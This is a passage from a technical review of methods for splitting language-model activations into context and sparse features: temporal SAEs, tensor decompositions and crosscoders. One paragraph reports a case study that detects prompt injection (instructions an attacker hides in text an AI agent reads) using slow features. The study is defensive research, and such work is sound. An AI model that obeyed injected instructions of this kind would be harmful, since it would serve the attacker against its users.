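which equals k if the activations spread evenly over k orthogonal directions. When they shuffled the tokens within each document, the estimate stayed nearly constant, so the growth does depend on order. They interpret it as a growing number of concepts per activation, but the measure compares documents and does not count the features active on a token. If each document had a single active feature, different from those of all other documents, the dimension would be high although every code had only one entry. A shared component can also lower the estimate. If one direction accounts for half of the activations' squared length, the estimate cannot exceed 4, and if its share falls to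 30%, the limit rises to 11. The growth may therefore partly reflect the fading of something all texts have in common near their start.

### Support switching

A fixed number of active latents can also break up smooth changes. Suppose the activations near some point vary in m independent directions, but the SAE has only K active latents, where K is less than m. While the same K latents are active, the decoder can only produce points in a flat K-dimensional region, which cannot cover all m dimensions. Lubana and colleagues conclude that an accurate SAE must use different sets of latents for nearby activations, which they call support switching.

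For example, suppose that K is 1 and the activations fill a small patch of a plane. Each latent covers only a line, so the SAE needs many latents, each for a narrow strip. As an activation drifts smoothly across the patch, one latent turns off and the next turns on, so the slow change appears in the code as a series of separate events.

The proof assumes a low reconstruction error, and its conclusion depends on how low. A single code can serve all activations that lie within the permitted error of one another, so switching is necessary only over larger distances. It is also unclear how often K is smaller than m in language models, because the dimension that grows with position describes the spread over documents, while m describes the possible small changes around one activation.

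### Temporal Feature Analysis, step by step

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. Both parts use the same dictionary D. For token t, the method works as follows:

1. Multiply the activations of this token and all earlier ones by Dᵀ, and replace negative values by zero.
2. Compare the result for token t (the query) with the results for the earlier tokens (the keys), and turn the comparisons into attention weights.
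3. Use these weights to average the earlier tokens' vectors. This gives the predictable code p_t.
4. Subtract Dp_t from the activation, multiply the remainder by Dᵀ, and keep only the largest strengths, as in a TopK or BatchTopK SAE. This gives the novel code n_t.
5. Rebuild the activation as D(p_t + n_t).

Training minimises the reconstruction error, with a sparsity constraint on n_t alone. The independence assumption therefore applies only to the novel codes, and the predictable codes can be correlated across tokens.

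TFA computes the predictable part using a query from the current token, so this part is not a pure forecast. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds that TFA scales the predicted code to best fit the current activation. If "Okafor" appears a second time after 300 tokens, TFA can use the query to find the earlier occurrence and copy its code. The name then counts as predictable, although it appears only briefly each time. TFA therefore separates content that resembles earlier tokens from content that doesn't, which corresponds only loosely to separating slow from fast.

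The method does not limit the rank of the predictable part, and the predictable codes have thousands of nonzero entries. But Lubana and colleagues measured an effective rank of about 20 to 30 for these codes, compared with about 390 to 410 for the novel ones. Reconstruction was about as good when they reduced the dimensions of the attention layer. The two codes mostly used different parts of the dictionary, roughly 2,000 directions for the predictable code and 8,000 for the novel one. Averaging over many tokens tends to produce similar vectors at neighbouring positions, so the attention step itself probably causes some of the low rank.

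### Why norm and variance disagree

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and ordinary SAEs on a billion tokens of Gemma-2-2B's activations. TFA explained 73% to 79% of the variance on stories, web text and code, compared with 72% to 79% for a BatchTopK SAE. Luo and colleagues later trained both on half as many tokens with 20 active latents, and TFA explained less of the variance than the SAE, 62% compared with 73%. TFA's attention layer also added about a billion parameters to the dictionary's other 75 million.

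The share of each part depends heavily on how one measures it:

| Text | Norm, predictable | Norm, novel | Variance explained, predictable | Variance explained, novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 76.2% | 23.5% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web text | 80.5% | 19.5% | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 74.2% | 26.0% | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Norm includes whatever stays constant, while variance measures only changes. Suppose a channel alternates between 9 and 11. The constant 10 accounts for 99% of the average squared value but none of the variance, which comes entirely from the alternation. In TFA, averaging over earlier tokens reproduces anything that all tokens share, so the predictable part can have a large norm without containing any information about the particular text. An ordinary SAE's bias could also capture some of what all tokens share.

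Lubana and colleagues point out that the predictable part's share of the norm, about 80%, matches the 80% of variance explained by projecting onto 500 tokens of context. But they subtracted the mean before projecting, so the 80% of variance should be compared with the variance explained by the predictable part, which is only 11% to 17%. The projection fits 500 coefficients that can have either sign, whereas attention forms averages with positive weights.

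The boundary between the parts also depends on training. When the model had only the predictable part, it explained 29% to 40% of the variance, so in the full model the novel part explains some of the variance that attention could have explained. This can happen because the decoder depends only on the sum p_t + n_t, so only the limits on what each code can produce determine how the sum is divided between them.

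Lubana and colleagues describe a competition between the novel and predictable parts. The novel part dominates early in training because reconstruction is easier than prediction, and the predictable part takes over later. In Llama, the novel part often took over again and left the predictable part useless until the researchers replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the network, the predictable part did not dominate. The researchers suggest that deeper layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need. The competition may instead have ended differently at that layer. Repeated runs with separate losses for the two parts could help distinguish between these explanations.

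### Is the predictable part slow?

For short stories, Lubana and colleagues separated slow from fast changes in the activations with a Fourier transform, which writes a signal as a sum of waves. They put the boundary at a tenth of the highest possible frequency, so the slow part consists of waves longer than about 20 tokens. They then used CKA, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how similarly two representations arrange the same tokens:

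| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, although averaging over earlier tokens would smooth almost any signal. This result shows that TFA splits activations into two parts roughly by how quickly they change, but not that the network itself processes those parts differently.

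For a test closer to meaning, they had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes of event and label where each event began and ended. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Novel codes and ordinary SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. However, tokens from the same event are also closer together on average, and neighbouring tokens have nearly the same context to average over. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances would show how much the event boundaries contribute.

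They also compared 50 garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader at first, with unambiguous versions. For example, they paired "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, with "The sailors man the boat". In the predictable code, the similarity between the subject and the verb was nearly the same in both versions, while in the other codes it varied a lot. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable code keeps the correct reading available. But the code at "man" can't depend on whether "the boat" or "sat down" comes next, so it can't contain a resolved reading. Stable similarity could also result from smoothing, because neighbouring words share most of their context.

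An intervention gives more direct evidence. Lubana and colleagues arranged nine unrelated words in a grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk over it, so the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the text. Plots of the predictable code recovered the grid. They then edited the last token's representation to match a different word's place in the grid. When made with the predictable code, the edit changed the next-word predictions as intended for four of the nine words. It also worked with the novel code for two of those four, so both codes contain information that affects the predictions.

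### A timescale for each feature

TFA separates two kinds of information that are defined in advance. Luo and colleagues instead let every feature have its own timescale. They first checked whether the features of ordinary SAEs persist. After a feature becomes active, the activation's component along its direction rises above average, and they measured how much of that rise remains τ tokens later. It fell roughly as τ^(−0.32) in natural documents and about as τ^(−0.9) in text made of sentences from different documents. These rates imply that after 64 tokens, 26% of the lag-1 value remains in natural documents and 2% in the mixed text. Features in real text are therefore far from independent across tokens, even when they were learned by an SAE that ignores token order.

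This persistence had little practical benefit. Using the previous token's codes to correct an SAE's reconstruction, with each feature contributing only along its own direction, reduced the error by less than 1%. The gain disappeared when the earlier codes came from unrelated text.

A Persistent SAE computes a sparse activation a_t for each feature, as usual, and then updates a state h_t:

h_t = λh_(t−1) + (1 − λ)a_t

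The decoder rebuilds the network's activation from the states. Each feature has its own learned persistence λ, between 0 and 0.999 (unrelated to the penalty weight λ). At λ = 0 a feature's state is its current activation, and at λ = 0.9 it is an average in which a token's weight falls by 10% with each step.

On Gemma, this model explained 73% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. About 560 features had a nonzero state on an average token, but only about 23 received new activation. With only the 20 largest entries per token, it explained 69%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, so most of the leftover states contribute little.

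The timescales it learns are short. In Pythia-160M, the median persistence is about 0.13, and 95% of features are below 0.45, so their states lose more than half their strength in one step. The median rises to 0.34 in Pythia-12B. The most persistent of the example slow features that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma has λ = 0.918, so its state halves in about eight tokens. A topic can last for hundreds of tokens, so a slow feature has to reactivate repeatedly to follow it.

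In a case study on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the instructions at the end of the injected text, then tested it up to 350 tokens later. The states of the slowest 1% of features retained the signal better than the fast features or ordinary SAEs did. However, a feature with λ = 0.918 keeps only 1.4% of its earlier state after 50 tokens. Nearly all of the later signal in such features must therefore come from renewed activation, which means that the network's own activations still contain the information. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the retained state and renewed activation contribute.

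The slow features also indicate what a text is about. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained linear classifiers to identify the subject at each token. They compared the Persistent SAE with an ordinary SAE and with a simple moving average of the ordinary SAE's codes:

| Representation | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
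| BatchTopK SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Moving average of its codes, λ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest features first | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

For the other two representations, they picked the 1% at random. The Persistent SAE concentrates information about the subject in a few features without using any labels, and still reconstructs the activations well. But when all features are available, the moving average identifies the subject best. So the ordinary codes already contained this information, spread over many features and tokens, and averaging was enough to expose it.

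### Rewarding agreement between neighbours

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) build slowness into training and leave the SAE's architecture unchanged. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level information, such as subject matter, and the other 80% for low-level information, such as grammar. The high-level latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the low-level latents improve that reconstruction.

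An additional loss encourages the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens to agree. Let u_t be the high-level code of token t in one text, and let s be cosine similarity. The main term is

−log [ exp(s(u_t, u_(t−1))) / Σ_j exp(s(u_t, u_(t−1)^j)) ]

where j runs over all the texts in the training batch, including this one. The loss is low if u_t resembles the previous token of its own text more than it resembles tokens of other texts. The comparison with other texts is essential, because otherwise a code that never changed would be a perfect solution.

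Bhalla and colleagues measured smoothness by the largest jump in each latent's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, the high-level latents were smoother, scoring 0.10 against 0.15 for the low-level ones. The SAE explained 75% of the variance, about as much as the alternatives. When they replaced the comparison between texts with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for predicting the subject of a question and by 10 points for predicting which question a token came from.

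What counts as "high-level" also depends on the distance over which the loss rewards agreement. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of the previous one improved prediction of which question a token came from by 11 points, but worsened prediction of word class by 10 points.

The smoothness result did not fully replicate. When Luo and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on Pythia-160M, the high-level latents were less smooth than the low-level ones (0.18 versus 0.11). In Gemma, the high-level latents were smoother, as in the original result. They also report that feature persistence does not clearly separate the two groups.

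### Slow but sparse features, and sudden changes

A feature can be both slow and sparse. Suppose a collection of 10,000 tokens contains one legal passage of 100 tokens. The legal topic is sparse because it is active on 1% of tokens, and slow because it stays active throughout the passage. With a nuclear norm, the penalty weight determines whether such a feature counts as background, as in the break-even example. Each temporal method treats it differently.

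In TFA, the topic of a legal passage belongs to the novel part on the first legal token, because no earlier token contains it. From then on, attention can copy the topic from earlier legal tokens, so it becomes predictable. The novel codes alone would therefore show the topic only briefly, at the start of the passage. When the text changes abruptly from law to cooking, attention may still bring in the legal topic, particularly if the document contains nothing else to attend to. The novel part then has to add the cooking topic and cancel whatever remains of the legal one.

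In a Persistent SAE, the topic can remain a single feature with a high λ, but the feature's state can rise much faster than it can fall. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the state should jump from 0 to 1. The encoder can do this with an activation of 10 on the first token and 1 on each later token. When the topic ends, the lowest possible activation is 0, so the state can fall by only 10% per token. It is still at 48% after seven tokens and 10% after 22. Other features must cancel the remainder, or it becomes reconstruction error. Frequent features of this kind would therefore raise the training loss, which may be one reason why training favours short timescales.

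Luo and colleagues examined sudden changes of subject in a sequence of four sentences, each on a different subject. They subtracted the sequence mean, then measured how much higher the cosine similarity was between tokens from the same subject than between tokens from different subjects. The difference was 0.57 for the slow features' states, 0.14 for the high-level group of a Temporal SAE, and 0.03 for the slow features' activations before averaging. The states adapt to each new subject, but the sizes of these differences are uncertain because they come from one sequence.

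After training, a Temporal SAE computes each code from only the current activation, so a high-level latent can switch off as soon as the network's representation changes. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, most of the strongest latents changed sharply at the boundaries, but some stayed active in later texts. As they suggest, this persistence must come from the network's activations, whereas in TFA or a Persistent SAE it could also come from the method.

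It may be better to assume that topics change rarely than that they change slowly. If a topic's strength has to rise from 0 to 1, a penalty on squared differences between neighbours is 1 for a single jump but only 0.1 for ten equal steps, so blurring the boundary lowers the penalty. A penalty on absolute differences is 1 in both cases. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) found that objects in natural video change by small amounts most of the time and occasionally by large ones. It proves that, under a model with such sparse changes, the hidden variables are identifiable up to order and sign.

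## Does adding layers as a third axis make the split unique?

Token order provides information that a shuffled matrix lacks, and depth provides more. A topic or name can persist in the residual stream over several layers while its strength changes. If we keep layers as a separate axis, the activations form a three-way array of channels, tokens and layers, and these changes in strength can help separate the parts.

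### Why a second layer helps

For a single layer, write the activations as X = ABᵀ. Each column of A is a direction over the channels, and the matching column of B is a token profile, which lists the strength of that direction on every token. As Sidiropoulos, De Lathauwer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, any invertible matrix M gives another factorisation of the same size:

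X = (AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

where M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of M. A single layer therefore needs sparsity or some other constraint to fix the directions.

Now suppose that a second layer contains the same parts in different proportions. In "Judge Okafor ruled", let the legal topic have strength 1 in both layers, while the name has strength 1 in the first layer and 2 in the second:

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 2 − layer 1 | Layer 2 − 2 × layer 1 |
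|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| Okafor | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| ruled | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |

Layer 2 minus t times layer 1 has rank one only at t = 1, where the topic cancels, and at t = 2, where the name cancels. The two layers therefore determine both parts, including the topic's strength on "Okafor", which a single layer could not determine. This does not require sparsity, incoherence or a known dictionary. But if the topic had doubled along with the name, the second layer would be twice the first and would add no information.

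For two layers, a general result from Sidiropoulos and colleagues shows that the parts are unique if their directions are linearly independent, their token profiles are linearly independent, and no two parts change by the same factor between the layers. The algebra resembles that of separating time series by autocovariance, which requires the sources to have different autocorrelations.

Adding layers also limits the exchange between background and features that made the split ambiguous when L, D and S were all unknown. A feature's direction can include part of a background direction only if the background loses a matching amount in every layer. If each part keeps the same direction and token profile across layers, this is possible only when the strengths of the feature and the background change in the same proportion from layer to layer.

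### The CP and Tucker decompositions

The CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition extends this idea to any number of layers. It writes the activation of channel j on token t in layer ℓ as

X_(j,t,ℓ) = Σ_r a_r(j) b_r(t) c_r(ℓ)

where r runs from 1 to R. Each component is the product of a direction a_r, a token profile b_r and a layer profile c_r, which gives the component's relative strength in each layer. The smallest R that reproduces the array exactly is its rank. R can exceed the number of channels, so the model allows superposition. It also treats context and events alike. A researcher would sort the components afterwards, for example by calling a component context if its token profile is dense or changes slowly.

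Neuroscientists use the same decomposition and call it tensor component analysis. Their arrays typically contain recordings of the same neurons over many trials. Each component consists of a group of neurons, a time course within the trial, and a strength that varies from trial to trial, for instance as an animal learns a task. In a language model, channels would correspond to neurons, tokens to time, and layers to trials. The analogy is weakest for layers, because trials repeat the same task, while each layer transforms the output of the one before.

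The Tucker decomposition is more flexible:

X_(j,t,ℓ) = Σ_p Σ_q Σ_s G_(p,q,s) U_(j,p) V_(t,q) W_(ℓ,s)

In a Tucker decomposition, the columns of U, V and W are again directions, token profiles and layer profiles, but the core array G lets every direction combine with every token profile and every layer profile. This brings back the rotation ambiguity, because one can multiply U by any invertible matrix and cancel the change by applying the inverse to G. The decomposition therefore identifies subspaces, as PCA does, but not individual features.

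Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) write in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* that efficient SVD-based algorithms can compute Tucker approximations, whereas computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general. A best CP approximation may not exist. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) report in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that this can happen for a set of arrays with positive volume, so the problem is not limited to rare cases.

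### How many components can be unique?

The best-known uniqueness condition comes from Joseph Kruskal, who published it in 1977. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. If k_A, k_B and k_C are the k-ranks of the matrices of directions, token profiles and layer profiles, the CP decomposition is unique, up to order and scale, whenever

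k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 channels and 26 layers, so k_A is at most 2,304 and k_C at most 26. With enough tokens, k_B can be as large as R. At these maximum values, the condition becomes 2,304 + 26 + R ≥ 2R + 2, or R ≤ 2,328. Even with all 26 layers, the condition can guarantee uniqueness for only 24 more components than there are channels.

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes. Other results are generic, which means that they hold with probability one if the entries of all three matrices come from continuous distributions. For I layers and J channels, and at least R tokens, the limits are:

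| Condition | Formula | Largest R for I = 26, J = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal, with the largest possible k-ranks | R ≤ I + J − 2 | 2,328 |
| De Lathauwer's generic condition | R(R − 1) ≤ I(I − 1)J(J − 1)/2 | 41,527 |
| Sharper generic condition | R ≤ (I − 1)(J − 1) | 57,575 |

Sidiropoulos and colleagues state both generic conditions. In *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) prove the sharper one for arrays with at least as many tokens as components. They add that, over the complex numbers, uniqueness generically fails above this limit.

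A dictionary of 16,384 features is seven times too large for Kruskal's condition but well within both generic limits. Larger dictionaries can exceed these limits. Public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 latents in each of the 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. If each latent represented a separate feature, the total would be about seven times the sharper limit. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is much larger, with 34 million latents.

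Sparse codes are not generic, because a random matrix from a continuous distribution has no zeros. This is a minor problem, because when the token profiles are linearly independent, the exact criterion given by Sidiropoulos and colleagues depends only on the directions and layer profiles. The sharper limit therefore also covers sparse token profiles if they are linearly independent, which is plausible with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

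The layer profiles are a bigger concern. If two components have proportional layer profiles, together they form an ordinary rank-two matrix multiplied by one profile, and the factors of that matrix can again be rotated freely. Suppose each feature enters the residual stream at some layer, keeps a constant strength, and either disappears at a later layer or stays to the end. Only 351 such profiles are possible over 26 layers, so each of 16,384 features would share its profile with about 46 others on average. This pattern is simplified, but the residual stream does preserve whatever later layers don't change. Small differences in strength would restore uniqueness in theory, although noise could easily hide them.

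Noise creates another problem for the generic limits. Any array of this size has an exact CP decomposition with 26 × 2,304 = 59,904 components, one for each pair of channel and layer, and random arrays with more than 59,904 tokens typically need all of them. Noisy activations will therefore almost certainly exceed the limit of 57,575. A researcher would have to fit fewer components and accept some error, but the theorems cover only exact decompositions. Choosing the number of components is also difficult, because Sidiropoulos and colleagues show that uniqueness fails if the model has more components than the array's rank, unless further constraints apply.

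### What each feature must keep constant

In exchange for uniqueness, the CP model requires each feature to keep the same direction and the same relative strengths across tokens in every layer. Only the feature's overall strength can change from one layer to the next.

Context cannot meet the second requirement in the earliest layers. Before the first attention step, a token's vector depends only on the token itself and possibly its position, so "ruled" can't yet contain a topic that comes from "Judge". Attention then copies the topic to later tokens. If the topic is only on "Judge" in layer 1 but on all three tokens in layer 2, its token profile changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The CP decomposition then needs two components for this topic, one for "Judge" in both layers and one for the two tokens that receive the topic in layer 2. Both components have the direction (1, 0, 0), so they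 can mix with each other and the decomposition is no longer unique.

A feature whose direction changes from u in early layers to v in later ones causes the same problem, because it also needs two components, this time with the same token profile. Keeping documents and positions as separate axes would make the model even less suitable, because the places where a name occurs are not the product of a document profile and a position profile.

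Borsoi and colleagues mention a more general model, the block term decomposition, which is a sum of low-rank arrays. It could represent a topic or a turning feature as one block, but the axes within a block would generally not be unique.

### Do features keep their directions?

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained one dictionary on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model, with a separate direction for each feature in each layer. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded in earlier and later layers, sometimes abruptly but often gradually. Many remained substantial in most or all layers. The features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Some directions changed quickly throughout the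 model, while others hardly changed.

They also compared the residual stream before a feed-forward step with the output of that step. They found that the directions of features present in both were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied a lot. They suggest that feed-forward layers pass on many features with the same meaning but in a different direction. If so, drift is part of how the network works and not just an error in the learned dictionary.

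Separately trained SAEs give rougher evidence. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched each latent to the one in the next layer with the closest direction. In Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% of the first layer's latents had no match in the second layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. The share without a match fell to 51.9% for the next pair of layers and below 5% for later pairs. In GPT-2, it fell from 86.8% for the first pair to 16.0% for the second.

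Directions could still change across later layers despite the low figures there, because a cosine of 0.3 allows an angle of about 73 degrees and small changes can accumulate. If a direction kept a cosine of 0.9 with its predecessor at each layer, always turning toward a new dimension, its cosine with the original would be only 0.35 after ten layers. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 leading dimensions of the dictionaries in adjacent layers. From the sixth layer on, the average cosine between these subspaces was 0.92 in GPT-2 but 0.51 in Gemma-2-2B. Differences between training runs probably account for some of the mismatch, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different latents.

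Directions drift less over a short run of neighbouring layers, so one could fit the CP model only there, but strengths also change less, and uniqueness depends on those changes. With eight layers of Gemma-2-2B, the sharper generic limit is still 7 × 2,303 = 16,121 components, but the method requires features whose strengths vary between layers while their directions stay fixed. The evidence so far suggests that strengths and directions often change together.

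### Robust tensor PCA

The CP decomposition doesn't require any part to be sparse. Robust tensor PCA extends robust PCA's L + S split to three axes and requires S to be sparse. The main difficulty is that a three-way array has several kinds of rank.

The most direct approach is principal component pursuit with a tensor nuclear norm, a convex substitute for CP rank. *On decomposability and subdifferential of the tensor nuclear norm* (2025) proves a recovery guarantee for this approach that reduces to the known matrix result for two axes. However, computing this norm is NP-hard, so the convex problem is intractable. The ambiguity from the matrix case also remains, since no method can recover an L that is itself sparse.

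Tubal rank is easier to compute. One applies a Fourier transform along the third axis, which produces a series of matrices, and the tubal rank is the largest of their ranks. *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2017) uses a nuclear norm based on this idea. For an array of size n₁ × n₂ × n₃, it proves exact recovery with the weight

λ = 1/√(max(n₁, n₂) n₃)

if L is incoherent, its tubal rank is not too large, and S is reasonably sparse. In *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis with A New Tensor Nuclear Norm* (2018), S can fill a fixed fraction of the entries if their positions are random. Simulations with arrays of 100 × 100 × 50 entries recovered both parts over a wide range of ranks and sparsity levels. *Robust Tensor Principal Component Analysis* (2020) replaces random positions with a deterministic condition, a three-way version of rank-sparsity incoherence.

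These guarantees don't suit a language model well, because a Fourier transform along the layers treats the last layer as adjacent to the first, and nothing in a transformer corresponds to that. Driggs, Becker and Boyd-Graber (2019), in another paper titled *Tensor Robust Principal Component Analysis*, avoid tubal rank by building their norm directly from rank-one arrays. In their experiments, a non-convex version of the method recovered arrays whose rank exceeded the length of every axis. Superposition would require ranks this high.

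But all these methods assume that few individual entries of S are nonzero. A third axis makes this even less realistic, because a name that persists through all 26 layers can change all 59,904 numbers for its token. The remedy is again to write S as a sparse code multiplied by a dictionary.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder does this for several layers at once. In the version that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, an encoder combines the activations x_ℓ of all layers into one sparse code f, and a separate decoder for each layer rebuilds the activations:

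f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E_ℓ x_ℓ + b)

x̂_ℓ = D_ℓ f + b_ℓ

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖x_ℓ − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_ℓ ‖d_(i,ℓ)‖

where d_(i,ℓ) is the direction of latent i in layer ℓ. Each latent can thus have a different direction in every layer, but its token profile is the same in all of them, up to scale. This solves the problem of drift but not the problem of a topic that spreads between tokens. A crosscoder can represent such a topic only by using several latents or by accepting some error.

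Because its directions are free, a crosscoder is an ordinary SAE trained on the activations of all layers stacked into one long vector. It therefore has the same rotational ambiguity as a matrix factorisation, and only sparsity can remove it. Background and features can also again be exchanged, because we can add a stacked background direction to any latent and compensate in L.

Stacking may still make the dictionary easier to identify. Two features that overlap strongly in one layer may be nearly orthogonal in others. If they have equal strength in eight layers, with a cosine of 0.3 in one layer and zero in the rest, their stacked directions have a cosine of less than 0.04. Eight layers of Gemma-2-2B also have 18,432 channels in total, more than the 16,384 latents in a commonly used dictionary size. This benefit disappears if every feature keeps the same direction and strength in all layers,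 because stacking then leaves the overlaps unchanged.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which shows that the layers contain much redundant structure. But the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) later released crosscoders with up to about a million latents for four layers of each Gemma 3 model. Each latent's encoder uses only one layer and its decoder rebuilds that layer and later ones, so later layers cannot influence the description of earlier ones.

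A latent with a direction in every layer may still depend on only a few layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers and measured how much each latent's strength changed when they set each layer's activations to zero in turn. They added up the changes over the layers and divided by the largest, which gives a score from 1 (one layer matters) to 8 (all matter equally). Standard crosscoders averaged about 2, but the same score computed from the lengths of the decoder directions was above 7.

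The underlying features may still exist in more than two layers. If a feature is present in all eight, the encoder can detect it in one and the decoders can rebuild it in the others. The result does show that a latent's direction in a layer is weak evidence that the crosscoder detected the feature there.

Demou and colleagues then built the encoder and decoder weights from low-rank tensors and, during training, hid each layer from the encoder with 5% probability. On Gemma-2-2B, explained variance rose from 78% to 86%, close to the 87% for SAEs trained on single layers. On Pythia-410M, the average dependence score roughly doubled, but only with both changes. Hiding layers trains latents to work when layers are missing, which is also what the score measures, so a higher score is not independent evidence that the network's own features span more layers.

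The low-rank tensors here describe the crosscoder's weights, not the activations, so the CP uniqueness conditions don't apply to the features the crosscoder finds.

### Has anyone combined the two parts across layers?

A full model over tokens and layers would be

X_ℓ = L_ℓ + D_ℓ S + E_ℓ

where the codes S are the same in all layers and the background matrices L_ℓ together form a low-rank array. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to a language model, and, as with a single layer, no published theorem appears to guarantee recovery.

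The August 2026 survey by Tarasov and colleagues lists only three substantive studies that use tensor methods for interpretability. One analyses feed-forward layers whose weights form a three-way array, another adds products of latents to an SAE's decoder, and the third rewrites a whole transformer as a four-way array that depends on the input. None splits activations into a sparse part and a low-rank part over tokens and layers.

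Keys and values, the vectors that attention stores for each token, provide some indirect evidence about whether L_ℓ could have low rank along the layer axis. Tarasov and colleagues describe an analysis by Krishnan and Schulz in which the keys and values of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B were more redundant along the tokens and channels than along the layers, where they had nearly full rank. A few layer profiles would therefore describe them poorly. But each layer computes its keys and values with its own weight matrices, so even an unchanged residual stream could produce different vectors in every layer. Measuring the residual stream's rank along the layer axis, separately for the context component and the remainder, would be a more direct test.

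## How can one tell whether the recovered parts are the network's own?

Extra layers can make a decomposition unique, but a unique decomposition may still describe the text rather than the network. Apollo Research's 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which its computations use.

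A decomposition can recover structure in the data that the network does not use. For example, a small network might compute a function of two inputs, x and y, and treat them as unrelated. If every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve, the activations lie on a transformed copy of that curve. A good decomposition will find the curve, although nothing in the network depends on it. A context component could arise in the same way. The tokens of a legal document share vocabulary and grammar, so their activations may share a direction whether or not a later layer uses it.

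In another example, ten neurons approximate x², and the next layer receives only one weighted sum of them. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space therefore matters, but neither the PCA objective nor the SAE objective favours it. The other nine dimensions may have no function, yet X = L + DS + E has to account for them, and a method that minimises E will put them into L or DS. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the related point that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations.

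Sparsity can also favour the wrong units. Suppose a network represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", activates one latent per object, while an SAE with separate latents for colours and shapes activates two.

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that steering or removing a direction is enough to find out whether the model uses it. The authors replied that this gives some evidence, but that a direction merely close to the true one would pass the same test. Another reader thought finding "blue square" was valuable even if the model works with "blue" and "square", because both descriptions are in human terms. The reply was that the same argument would justify using the raw channels, which represent the activations perfectly. A third reader pointed out that crosscoders,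 which the post recommends as a step forward, have the same weakness. A layer that only rotates the curve passes it on intact, so a crosscoder trained on both layers will find it too. The authors agreed and also conceded that their examples are not a conclusive argument against starting from activations.

### Planted data

The most controlled test uses activations with a known answer. One chooses r background directions U, a dictionary D, sparse codes S and some noise, adds the parts together, and checks whether the method recovers them. The overlap between features and background can be set exactly by building each feature direction as

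d = √(1 − γ²) w + γu

where u is a unit vector in the span of U and w is a unit vector orthogonal to that span. One can then vary γ, r and the number of active features separately. It is important to include r = 0. A method with a permanent low-rank path will report a component even then, and its size shows how much "background" sparse features produce by themselves.

The published benchmarks plant sparse features but no separate L, and SAEs already have difficulty recovering those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per sample. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none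 of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any latent. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

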